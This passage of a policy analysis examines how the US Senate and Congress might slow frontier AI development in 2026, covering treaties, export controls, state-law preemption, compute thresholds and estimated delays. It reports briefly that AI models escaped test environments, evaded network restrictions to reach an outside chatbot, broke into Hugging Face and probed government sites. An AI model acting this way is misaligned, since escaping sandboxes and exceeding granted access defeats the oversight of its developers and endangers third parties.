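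Senators can get more by asking a nominee for a promise. In 1973 they would not confirm Elliot Richardson as attorney general until he agreed to appoint an independent prosecutor for the Watergate scandal. When President Nixon later ordered Richardson to fire the prosecutor, Richardson kept his word and resigned, but Nixon had another official fire the prosecutor that same evening.

The most useful post for AI is probably the under secretary of commerce for industry and security, who runs export controls. If the job came open, senators could ask the nominee to promise to publish the reasons for any order restricting a model, and to tell Congress about serious incidents within 48 hours. No court would enforce these promises. Trump could also leave an acting official in the job, normally for up to 210 days and longer while a nomination is pending. At best, senators would get an official willing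 to use existing legal powers to delay a model.

### A treaty on AI development

A treaty could slow development in several countries at once, which would answer the industry's main objection to an American pause. The president must negotiate the treaty, and two-thirds of the senators present must then approve it. If all 100 attended, the 56 Democrats would need 11 Republican votes. The Senate can attach conditions to its approval, or adopt a resolution urging the president to start talks, but it cannot make the president negotiate.

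In September Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on the dangers of AI. Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An agreement only to share information doesn't need the Senate's consent, so senators have little control over its terms.

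A treaty that limited training would usually also need a statute, because only Congress can create federal crimes and pay for inspectors. The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. The Senate approved it in April 1997, by 74 to 26, and Congress passed the law applying it to American companies in October 1998. An AI treaty that took as long would come too late for the models that worry senators now. Its statute would also need 60 votes in the Senate and a majority in the House.

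The Council of Europe's treaty on AI should take effect next year, according to Hickok and Rotenberg. The United States signed it in 2024. The treaty concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but it doesn't limit training or require a waiting period before release.

### Powers the president already has

In September, Trump called the government's existing powers adequate, referring to its criminal and regulatory authority over AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Three existing laws could affect frontier models, but none clearly lets the president stop a company from selling a model to Americans.

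| Law | What it plausibly reaches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Information about models, and priority for government orders, perhaps including computing power | It was written to get companies to produce things, not to stop them |
| Export controls | Foreign nationals' access to models, and exports of chips and unpublished weights | They generally exempt published weights and do not directly cover sales to Americans |
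| Emergency economic powers (IEEPA) | Dealings with foreign companies and users | They require a foreign threat and exempt "informational materials" |

Export controls are the strongest of the three. The Commerce Department can impose them quickly and with little court review. They can also affect American customers, as the June shutdown of Anthropic's models did. A developer that checked every customer's nationality could avoid that next time. The department is still expanding the controls. On November 16 it issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers, Lau and colleagues report.

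The other two are riskier for the government. A president could use the Defense Production Act to demand test results, as Biden did, or to claim scarce computing power for the military, which might slow a company's next training run. But if a president used the act to ban a release, the company would argue that Congress had never clearly authorized a ban. It could make the same argument against a ban under emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in the tariff case.

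The Senate cannot order the president to use any of these laws, because they let the executive branch decide when to act. A Senate resolution urging him to act would have no legal force, and only a statute could require him to. Senators have slightly more power to stop him. Any senator can force a vote on a resolution to end a national emergency, but the president can veto it.

### Do threats change what companies do?

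| Date in 2026 | Pressure from Congress | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| July | | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models, and OpenAI paused training |
| August 3 to 10 | A House subcommittee, Sanders and Casar wrote to companies | |
| Early September | Sanders announced the superintelligence ban | OpenAI released Astra |
| September 9 | Hawley and Blumenthal demanded records | |
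| September 12 | | Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman supported it |
| September 25 | | OpenAI announced a second training pause |
| September 30 to October 1 | Hawley's hearing and deadline | OpenAI resumed training |
| October 23 | | OpenAI announced that it would train frontier models without internet access |
| October 28 to 29 | House Democrats asked for 48-hour reports and a continued pause | No company publicly agreed |
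| November 30 | Democrats had won both chambers | Anthropic delayed its next frontier model |

OpenAI's pauses followed its own incidents more closely than they followed letters from Congress. Condon dates the first pause to July, before Sanders's letter and before the bipartisan briefing request that House Homeland Security Committee Democrats announced on August 3 in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused frontier training, again because an unreleased model had escaped its test environment.

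The second pause lasted 11 days. According to Exame, it followed an incident on September 20, when a model in training got around network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot. OpenAI later decided to train without internet access, partly because its own testing agents had found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave its models limited internet access, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports.

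But the order of events can't show that Congress had no effect. OpenAI might have resumed sooner if nobody in Washington had been watching, and executives have good reasons not to say that fear of a senator influenced them. Similarly, Anthropic's delay came four weeks after Democrats won the Senate, but that doesn't show that the election caused it.

Many others were pressuring the companies in the same weeks. California subpoenaed OpenAI, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI labs, and attorneys general from 15 states were asking about the Hugging Face break-in, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. After Anthropic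 disclosed more incidents, the White House told AI companies to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026).

The evidence would be stronger if a company did something specific that lawmakers had demanded and it had earlier refused. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic withheld the logs that Casar requested, and OpenAI did not wait for independent oversight before it resumed training. Nvidia is a better example of pressure working. Lau and colleagues report that before its chief executive was due to testify in early December, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to verify the location of its chips. But Congress was also close to passing chip controls, so Nvidia may have been responding more to the bills than to the hearings.

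Threats will be more credible in January, when Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas. Senator Markey has suggested they will issue many. However, many of the investigations listed in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) concern Nvidia, so frontier developers may not be investigated until later. Because subpoenas can compel only documents and testimony, developers will probably offer those long before they offer to delay a model.

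## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

Congress has been discussing AI rules for more than three years. At the first of his closed-door forums, in September 2023, Schumer asked the executives and researchers whether government should play a role in regulating AI, and by his account everyone raised a hand. In 2024, his bipartisan working group recommended spending at least $32 billion on AI development and safeguards, but little came of it, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026).

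Congress passed no frontier AI law under Biden, even though he had asked for AI legislation and Democrats ran the Senate, so Trump's opposition can't explain that failure. Thune and Klobuchar got an AI bill through committee at the time, as Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) notes, but the full Senate never passed it. A more likely reason is that few members felt any urgency. Senator Warner told ABC News, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

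OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 looked like it could prompt a law, but Congress did not pass one, partly because it had little time. When the alarm peaked in mid-September, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. But Congress can move quickly when a president wants it to. In 2008 it passed a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Bush administration's request.

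### What Trump and Johnson said

On September 14, two days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump asked online when industry leaders had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the next day that the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to, Roll Call reported. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had already told the labs to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission, according to Saunders's *AIPolitics 29* (2026).

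A company that slows down alone loses customers to rivals that don't. If companies agreed among themselves to delay their products, they might break antitrust law. A statute would solve both problems by binding all of them.

Johnson's opposition mattered more directly than Trump's, because the Speaker controls the House floor. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said in September that he had yet to see a serious AI bill reach the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trump never had to veto an AI bill, but his opposition gave Republican senators less reason to spend time on one. Several told Roll Call that their weekly policy lunch on September 15 had not covered AI regulation in depth.

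Republicans were divided, though. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida wanted a special session on AI. Senator Thom Tillis rejected the word "hoax", but he thought the industry should write the first rules, some of which Congress could then turn into law.

Trump's tone softened a little in late September, when he signed the accord that leaves room for later legislation. There is little sign that it has softened further since the midterms. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). After a series of technology outages in November, Vice President Vance said the administration saw no crisis coming but had to be prepared. In early December, the Associated Press still described Trump as bristling at anything that could hinder the industry.

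Johnson loses the speakership in January. Hakeem Jeffries, his likely successor, has said that Congress needs to "act urgently" on AI. This change removes the obstacle in the House, but the president could still veto a bill. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto as an opening for a light-touch law, since a stricter one would probably not survive.

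In its March 2026 framework, the Trump White House asked Congress to pass a law overriding state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", but opposed creating any new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Many Democrats would accept overriding state laws only in return for strong federal rules, and some would not accept it at all.

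### What the state laws require

Three states have passed laws aimed at frontier developers.

| State law | Takes effect | Main duties | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Similar, but report incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audits begin in 2028 | Similar | Yes, every year |

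Tam gives the starting dates in *United States*. California and New York can each fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and New York can fine it up to $3 million for later ones.

None of these laws sets a waiting period or requires approval before a release. New York came close with the version its legislature passed in June 2025, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The State of State AI Law* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a text much closer to California's before the bill became law. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first attempt, SB 1047, which would have made developers liable for critical harms and required them to build in a full shutdown capability. On November 18, 2026, California published new recommendations that include safety standards and ways for the state to respond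 to emergencies, according to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on December 11, 2025, tries to stop state AI laws without Congress. It created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge these laws, and it made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that Senator Schatz and five colleagues have introduced a bill to block the order.

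Federal pressure has worked in some states, however. Colorado replaced its broad AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the senate did not pass it. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), so Republican voters in his district, at least, did not punish him for the bill.

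### Three ways to write a preemption clause

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Each new House proposal in 2026 has included a weaker form of preemption than the last. The table shows how four of these proposals would affect two imaginary state laws, one requiring a safety audit every six months and another making developers wait 60 days before a release.

| Proposal | What it would displace | Six-month audit | 60-day wait |
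|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | State laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, for three years | Probably displaced | Probably displaced |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July | "New substantive obligations" on developers in three areas | Displaced | Unclear |
| Trahan's revision, November 19 | Only state laws less protective than the federal one | Survives | Probably survives |
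| SAFE AI Act outline, November 19 | Sponsors promise "a floor – not a ceiling" | Should survive | Should survive |

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the June draft defined "development" as anything a developer does before deployment. That definition would have covered all three state frontier laws.

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is narrower. It covers transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting, and it spares general laws, rules for companies that only use AI, protections for minors and the state's own purchases. If a court reads the clause literally, a waiting period falls outside all three areas, so the act might let California slow releases but not require an extra report. California could also argue that a law already in force imposes nothing "new", even though the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori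 Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. The sponsors should name the laws they mean in the bill.

On November 19 Trahan published a revised summary of her plan, which would keep state laws more protective than the federal one and displace weaker ones, "to create a federal floor", according to *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of AI (SAFE AI) Act. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties and let the government stop a model in an emergency. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Maloy saying that it "leaves room for Utah and other states". Neither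 plan had bill text by early December.

A federal floor is also hard to draft, because someone must decide whether the state or federal law is more protective. Suppose a state requires audits every six months but only from companies with $5 billion in revenue, while the federal law requires yearly audits from many more companies. Each law is stricter in one respect, so neither is clearly more protective. Congress could avoid most such disputes by instead letting a state rule stand whenever a company can comply with both laws.

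### One national rule or a federal minimum?

**The case for a single federal rule** is strongest for the timing of releases. A developer cannot easily keep an online model out of one state. If California required a 60-day wait and New York 90 days, most companies would probably wait 90 days everywhere, and New York's legislature would have set the pace for Texans, who did not elect it. Different tests would be worse than different deadlines, because a model altered to pass one state's test might need retesting for another. Ball also argues in a draft federal statute that a patchwork of rules on training and release fragments safety practices and hurts startups and open-source developers most.

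The industry's figures are less convincing than its principle. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption, so 94 percent of the saving depends on the group's own assumption about adoption. The group also counts 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but very few concern frontier models. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours already meets both California's normal deadline and New York's.

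**The case for a minimum** is that states could fill the gap if the federal rule turns out weak or a president doesn't enforce it. States can also update their laws without needing 60 votes in the US Senate. In a June letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" a preemption clause in court, Broadband Breakfast reports. On enforcement, Trahan's office pointed out in a June explainer that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standard too, so the federal government would not be "a single point of failure" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). But states could enforce only what Congress had written, even if it became outdated.

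The two cases are strongest on different subjects, so Congress could set one national rule for when a company may release a model and leave states free to demand more on audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection. Companies would get the uniformity that matters most to them, and California would keep its law.

Disagreement over preemption, or whether federal law should override state AI laws, explains much of the deadlock since 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. It explains little of the earlier inaction, because no state yet had a frontier AI law to override. Preemption also makes a deal harder to reach than most disputes do, because each concession gains votes on one side and loses them on the other. Trahan's move to a federal floor, which states could exceed, fits what Lieu, the incoming House Democratic caucus chair, has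 asked for, but Obernolte had not agreed to her changes when Lau and colleagues wrote on December 1.

### Supporters who want different laws

Even members who want strong rules disagree about what the rules should do.

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants the government to test models, whereas the FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private testers. His American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10 with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would give the National Security Agency 30 days to evaluate a model before release, and 30 more if needed. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it if the agency missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

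Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants a licensing system in which Congress itself would have to charter any AI company valued at $1 billion or more and approve the charter again every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Senators could presumably filibuster these approvals, so 41 of them might be able to close a company by blocking its charter. Hawley's September proposal relies on liability, and Sanders wants a ban. A new group called Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in early December to halt all frontier development.

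Most of these ideas are compatible. One bill could require testing, make reckless developers liable and allow emergency orders. Only a ban or an open-ended pause excludes the others, and even supporters of those could vote for testing as a first step. But the divisions have spread support across many bills, so none has looked close to passing and leaders have had no reason to give any of them floor time.

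Some supporters have also opposed each other's bills outright. A Democrat co-wrote the June draft, but within hours of its release, the leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

The committee system also slows legislation. The June draft ran to 269 pages and would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it into 11 bills. The House Science Committee approved its share of the bills in July. The FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce, where Obernolte was still hoping for a hearing in September. "It is a frustratingly slow process," he said, according to Saxena.

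By late November some senators had lost patience. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) describes how three of them responded after Axios reported that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic feared their strongest models were unsafe to release. All three agreed on the danger and the need to act, but they did not propose the same remedy. Mark Kelly asked for independent examiners inside the companies, and Sanders asked for an immediate pause. Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to put the issue off until next year, but his statement named no remedy.

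### What the companies want

The largest AI companies now say they want a federal law, though they disagree about what it should contain. Industry lobbying against regulation therefore probably does not fully explain why Congress has not passed one.

- **OpenAI** favors mandatory national safety rules. Its blueprint for them includes tests for severe risks, outside audits and a condition on government purchases. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that these depend on testing methods that don't exist yet. OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.
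- **Anthropic** wants outside evaluation and government power to block dangerous models, and has lobbied federal and state lawmakers for its framework since June. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports.
- **Google DeepMind's** chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-run regulator modeled on FINRA. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*.
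- **Meta** signed the September accord, and has put most of its political effort into electing state politicians who favor lighter rules.

These differences affected the Senate talks in September. OpenAI was the most supportive. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups worried that the result would let the industry police itself. Anthropic, which wanted stronger rules, may therefore have helped stall the bill that was closest to introduction.

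Companies have also spent heavily on lobbying and elections. In 2025, Meta spent about $26 million on federal lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic spent roughly $3 million each. Leading the Future, a political group that prefers one light national standard to state laws, said it raised $125 million that year. Its backers include Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action, in February 2026, and Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races in 2026.

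The money may have made some members cautious, but the industry still does not have the national standard its donors wanted, and it lost the 2025 Senate vote on state laws.

### Is it regulatory capture?

Sacks sees the industry's motives differently. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when companies get rules that serve their own interests, often by burdening smaller competitors. In August 2026 Sacks called Hassabis's proposed regulator a "DMV for AI" because models would have to wait for a test, comparing it to the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues.

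The worry has a precedent in meatpacking. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* recounts that the large Chicago meatpackers supported federal meat inspection in 1906 and persuaded Congress to make taxpayers fund it, while smaller packers had to meet the same requirements. But customers also got inspected meat. A company can have selfish reasons for wanting a good rule, so senators have to look at whom the rule burdens.

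In October 2026, Sacks charged more specifically that Anthropic's draft bill, which treats models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the compute threshold alone, because a training run of that size costs only about $14 million at $2 per chip-hour, and many startups can raise that much. But Anthropic's published framework exempts companies below certain levels of AI revenue and research spending, and the company told Politico that the draft represents the framework's proposals, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths* reports. If the bill keeps that exemption, its costs would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals, and a startup would face them only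 after becoming a very large company.

The queue for review is a stronger objection, and Gottheimer's bill addresses it by letting a company release its model if the reviewer is late. Capture could still happen through the auditors. If only three firms qualify to assess frontier models, the largest developers could book them all, and a new competitor might wait months for a slot. A law that requires private audits should therefore let government testers do the assessments when no auditor is available.

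### Why public support has not been enough

Most Americans seem to want more regulation. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", the Associated Press reports. In an early 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans, according to Hendrix. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, says 81 percent of voters in its own poll wanted candidates who support AI safety, but this may overstate support because few people would tell a pollster that they oppose safety.

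These answers show the general direction people favor, but senators have to vote on a particular bill. A person who thinks AI is moving too fast might favor a 60-day test, a permanent ban, or just a rule against chatbots for children. The questions also don't mention drawbacks, such as a longer wait for a better medical model.

The exit poll found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. But the question combined two issues, so someone angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as someone afraid of superintelligence. Candidates in both parties campaigned on job losses, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), so winning in November did not commit most of them to a frontier AI rule.

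Broad public support has failed to produce a law before. In 2013, about nine in ten Americans favored background checks for all gun buyers, but a bipartisan bill to expand the checks got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. Voters who opposed the bill cared more about the issue than most of its supporters did and were more likely to choose candidates based on it.

AI may come to matter that much to voters, but for now senators have easier ways to respond. Crowell & Moring reports that on November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bipartisan bill that would speed up construction permits and protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers. Senators who supported it can tell voters that Congress is acting on AI without having to take a position on frontier models.

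## Would such a law slow AI down in practice?

A law that only delayed releases would make customers wait for new models but would probably do little to slow their development. A law that also limited internal use, or the computing power companies use for research, could slow development more. How much more depends on when the rules take effect, which models they cover and how China responds.

### Legal deadlines and release dates

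Between September 3 and November 18, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released at least eight frontier models, about one every ten days. OpenAI's Astra came first. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on September 22, then Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Google released four Gemini 4 models from mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

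The table compares that pace with the FRONTIER Act's deadlines, assuming that the president signs the act on March 1, 2027.

| Date | What the act requires | New models since signature, at the autumn 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Developers publish a report with each new model, and the commerce secretary can issue emergency orders | 0 |
| August 28, 2027 | The under secretary finishes the main rules | 19 |
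| March 1, 2028 | Large developers have published safety frameworks and hired outside auditors | 39 |
| Late August 2028 or later | The largest developers have retained an IVO | 57 |

The last column is rough, because autumn 2026 was a busy season and some of the eight models are closely related. But developers would clearly release and replace several generations of models before anyone audited a developer under the act. The March 2028 deadline is only for hiring the auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. If the company publishes its safety framework the same day, the auditor will have little to check at first.

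OpenAI said in September that it aimed to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but progress seems to be getting faster. The nonprofit METR estimates that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?*.

The act's timetable would matter less if the most dangerous models were many years away, but sponsors who expect them sooner could shorten it. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, so Congress could require companies to start following those frameworks within 30 days of the act's signing and continue until the federal rules are ready. The AI Futures Project argues that the government could require American companies to slow down today with "essentially no further preparation".

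### Using a model before releasing it

As published, S. 2938 defines deployment as giving access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Under that definition, a company that finishes a model and keeps it in its own data centers has not deployed it, so the company can immediately put thousands of copies to work on building the next one. The Energy Department's testers might learn that the model is dangerous, but the bill wouldn't let the department stop the company from using it internally.

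A 60-day wait before release would leave the same gap. The successor would arrive no later, and might arrive slightly sooner, because chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead.

Companies already hold models back for long periods. Anthropic withheld Mythos from general release between February and June 2026, according to Tech Trenches. Companies also rely heavily on AI to build AI. Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, and Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", according to Freedom Bunker.

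| Proposal | Does it reach internal use? |
|---|---|
| S. 2938 (Hawley and Blumenthal) | Only through testing and requests for information |
| Cantwell's outline | The audit is a condition for selling a model, not for using it internally |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Only if the company also offers the system to others |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, through risk reports, IVO reviews and emergency orders, but with no waiting period |
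| Amodei's principles | Yes, with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a model can help build its successors |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Yes, by pausing training and banning "AI building AI" |

The FRONTIER Act would make large developers send the government a summary of the risks of using their models internally every three months, unless the two agreed on another schedule. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 48 days after Opus 5.5, so a company could finish a model, use it to improve the next one and replace it between two reports. The commerce secretary could stop this with an emergency order, but only after finding out about it. The bill's sponsors could add a requirement that companies notify the government within a few days of starting to use a new frontier model internally.

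The sponsors of S. 2938 could close the gap in their bill by adding a few words to its definition of deployment, so that it includes using a system to design or train another one. They would probably want an exception for safety research, and companies might claim it for other work. Anthropic has promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for the first 14 days, but it exempts alignment, security and safety work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which projects qualify. Under a law, the evaluators that Amodei wants to place inside companies could check those decisions.

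### Which models would a 10^26 threshold cover?

Outsiders don't know exactly how many models exceed 10^26 operations, because leading developers rarely publish their training compute. A training run of that size costs about $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. The largest companies can easily afford that, so most of the eight autumn releases probably exceed the threshold.

The number of models above a fixed threshold will rise quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) predicted that more new models would cross it each year than the year before. A law written for a handful of companies could eventually cover many models that are nowhere near the frontier. The FRONTIER Act deals with this by letting the under secretary raise the threshold.

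But gains in efficiency can also leave the threshold too high. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations in 2027 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2030, and the cost would fall to

$139 million ÷ 2^3 ≈ $17 million

Many startups could afford that. Their models would be as capable as ones the act covered in 2027 but would not count as frontier models. The startups would not have to report safety incidents, and the secretary could not issue an emergency order, because both provisions apply only to frontier models. The under secretary cannot lower the threshold, so Congress would have to pass another law to cover these models.

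Congress could instead define the threshold relative to the largest training run so far. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts that a rule for all models within a factor of ten of the largest would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A relative threshold suits a waiting period, which is meant to slow the leaders, but is much less suited to a rule about weapons. If the largest run reached 10^28 operations, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a model trained with 5 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even if it could design a virus. The law could therefore use the relative threshold for waiting periods and let government testers add any model with a dangerous ability, regardless of its training compute.

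The law also has to specify which training counts. Pretraining gives a model its basic abilities, and post-training improves it at particular tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67 percent in early 2024 to a projected 7 percent by late 2026, while post-training's share rose from about 5 to 55 percent. A threshold that counted only pretraining could miss very capable models. The House text of the FRONTIER Act counts both. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power used to train a system, which probably includes post-training, but the sponsors should say so.

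### How much time would a delay buy?

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, estimates that Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The project runs its model of AI progress with and without the delay, under a wide range of assumptions, and compares when those capabilities arrive. Lifland thinks the result is slightly too low.

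The effect is so small because Anthropic has stopped only one activity. Its researchers can keep running experiments and improving the models they already have. Qian's figures allow a rough check. If pretraining takes 7 percent of a company's compute and all other work continues, stopping it for 42 days costs about

0.07 × 42 ≈ 3 days

of work. The close match is partly luck, since pretraining may matter much more than its share of compute suggests.

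Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research should do more. Lifland estimates that if the company kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly short. Häggström optimistically assumes that Claude would go through six more generations once self-improvement took off. Even then, the waits would add up to only

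6 × 14 = 84 days

and that overstates the delay, because research would continue with the previous model. Still, sponsors can learn something from Lifland's comparison. A two-week limit on how a company uses its best model may slow AI more than a six-week delay in starting to train the next one.

A rule that bound every American developer could delay dangerous capabilities for longer than one company slowing down alone, because no rival could simply overtake the company that slowed down. Suppose, using invented dates, that Anthropic would reach some dangerous capability on June 1, 2028, and a competitor would reach it on June 11. Delaying only Anthropic by 42 days would postpone the capability by ten days, because the competitor would still reach it on June 11, whereas delaying both companies by 42 days would postpone it by the full 42.

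A law could also make delays easier to verify. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Congress could require companies to notify the government of each large training run, with penalties for lying.

Even a law that bound every company would achieve little if it restricted the wrong activity. If delaying pretraining by six weeks slows one company's progress by only a few days, requiring every company to do the same would probably slow the whole industry by only a few days too.

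Limits on computing power might have a much larger effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. It finds that if compute grew half as fast, task length would also grow half as fast. If task length now doubles every six months, a 16-fold increase would take two years at the current rate and four years if compute growth halved. The paper assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. If AI systems could keep improving their own software without more chips, the delay would be shorter.

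Sanders's data center moratorium would directly limit the growth of compute. Lifland prefers a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which would leave them free to serve customers. But an inspector would have to tell which of a data center's compute is used for research and which serves customers, and that is harder than checking whether a data center is being built.

### Would China take the lead?

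Amodei warned in September, in a passage quoted by Qian, that Chinese projects "will pull ahead" if American companies slow down by more than their lead. How much the United States can slow down without falling behind therefore seems to depend on the size of its lead.

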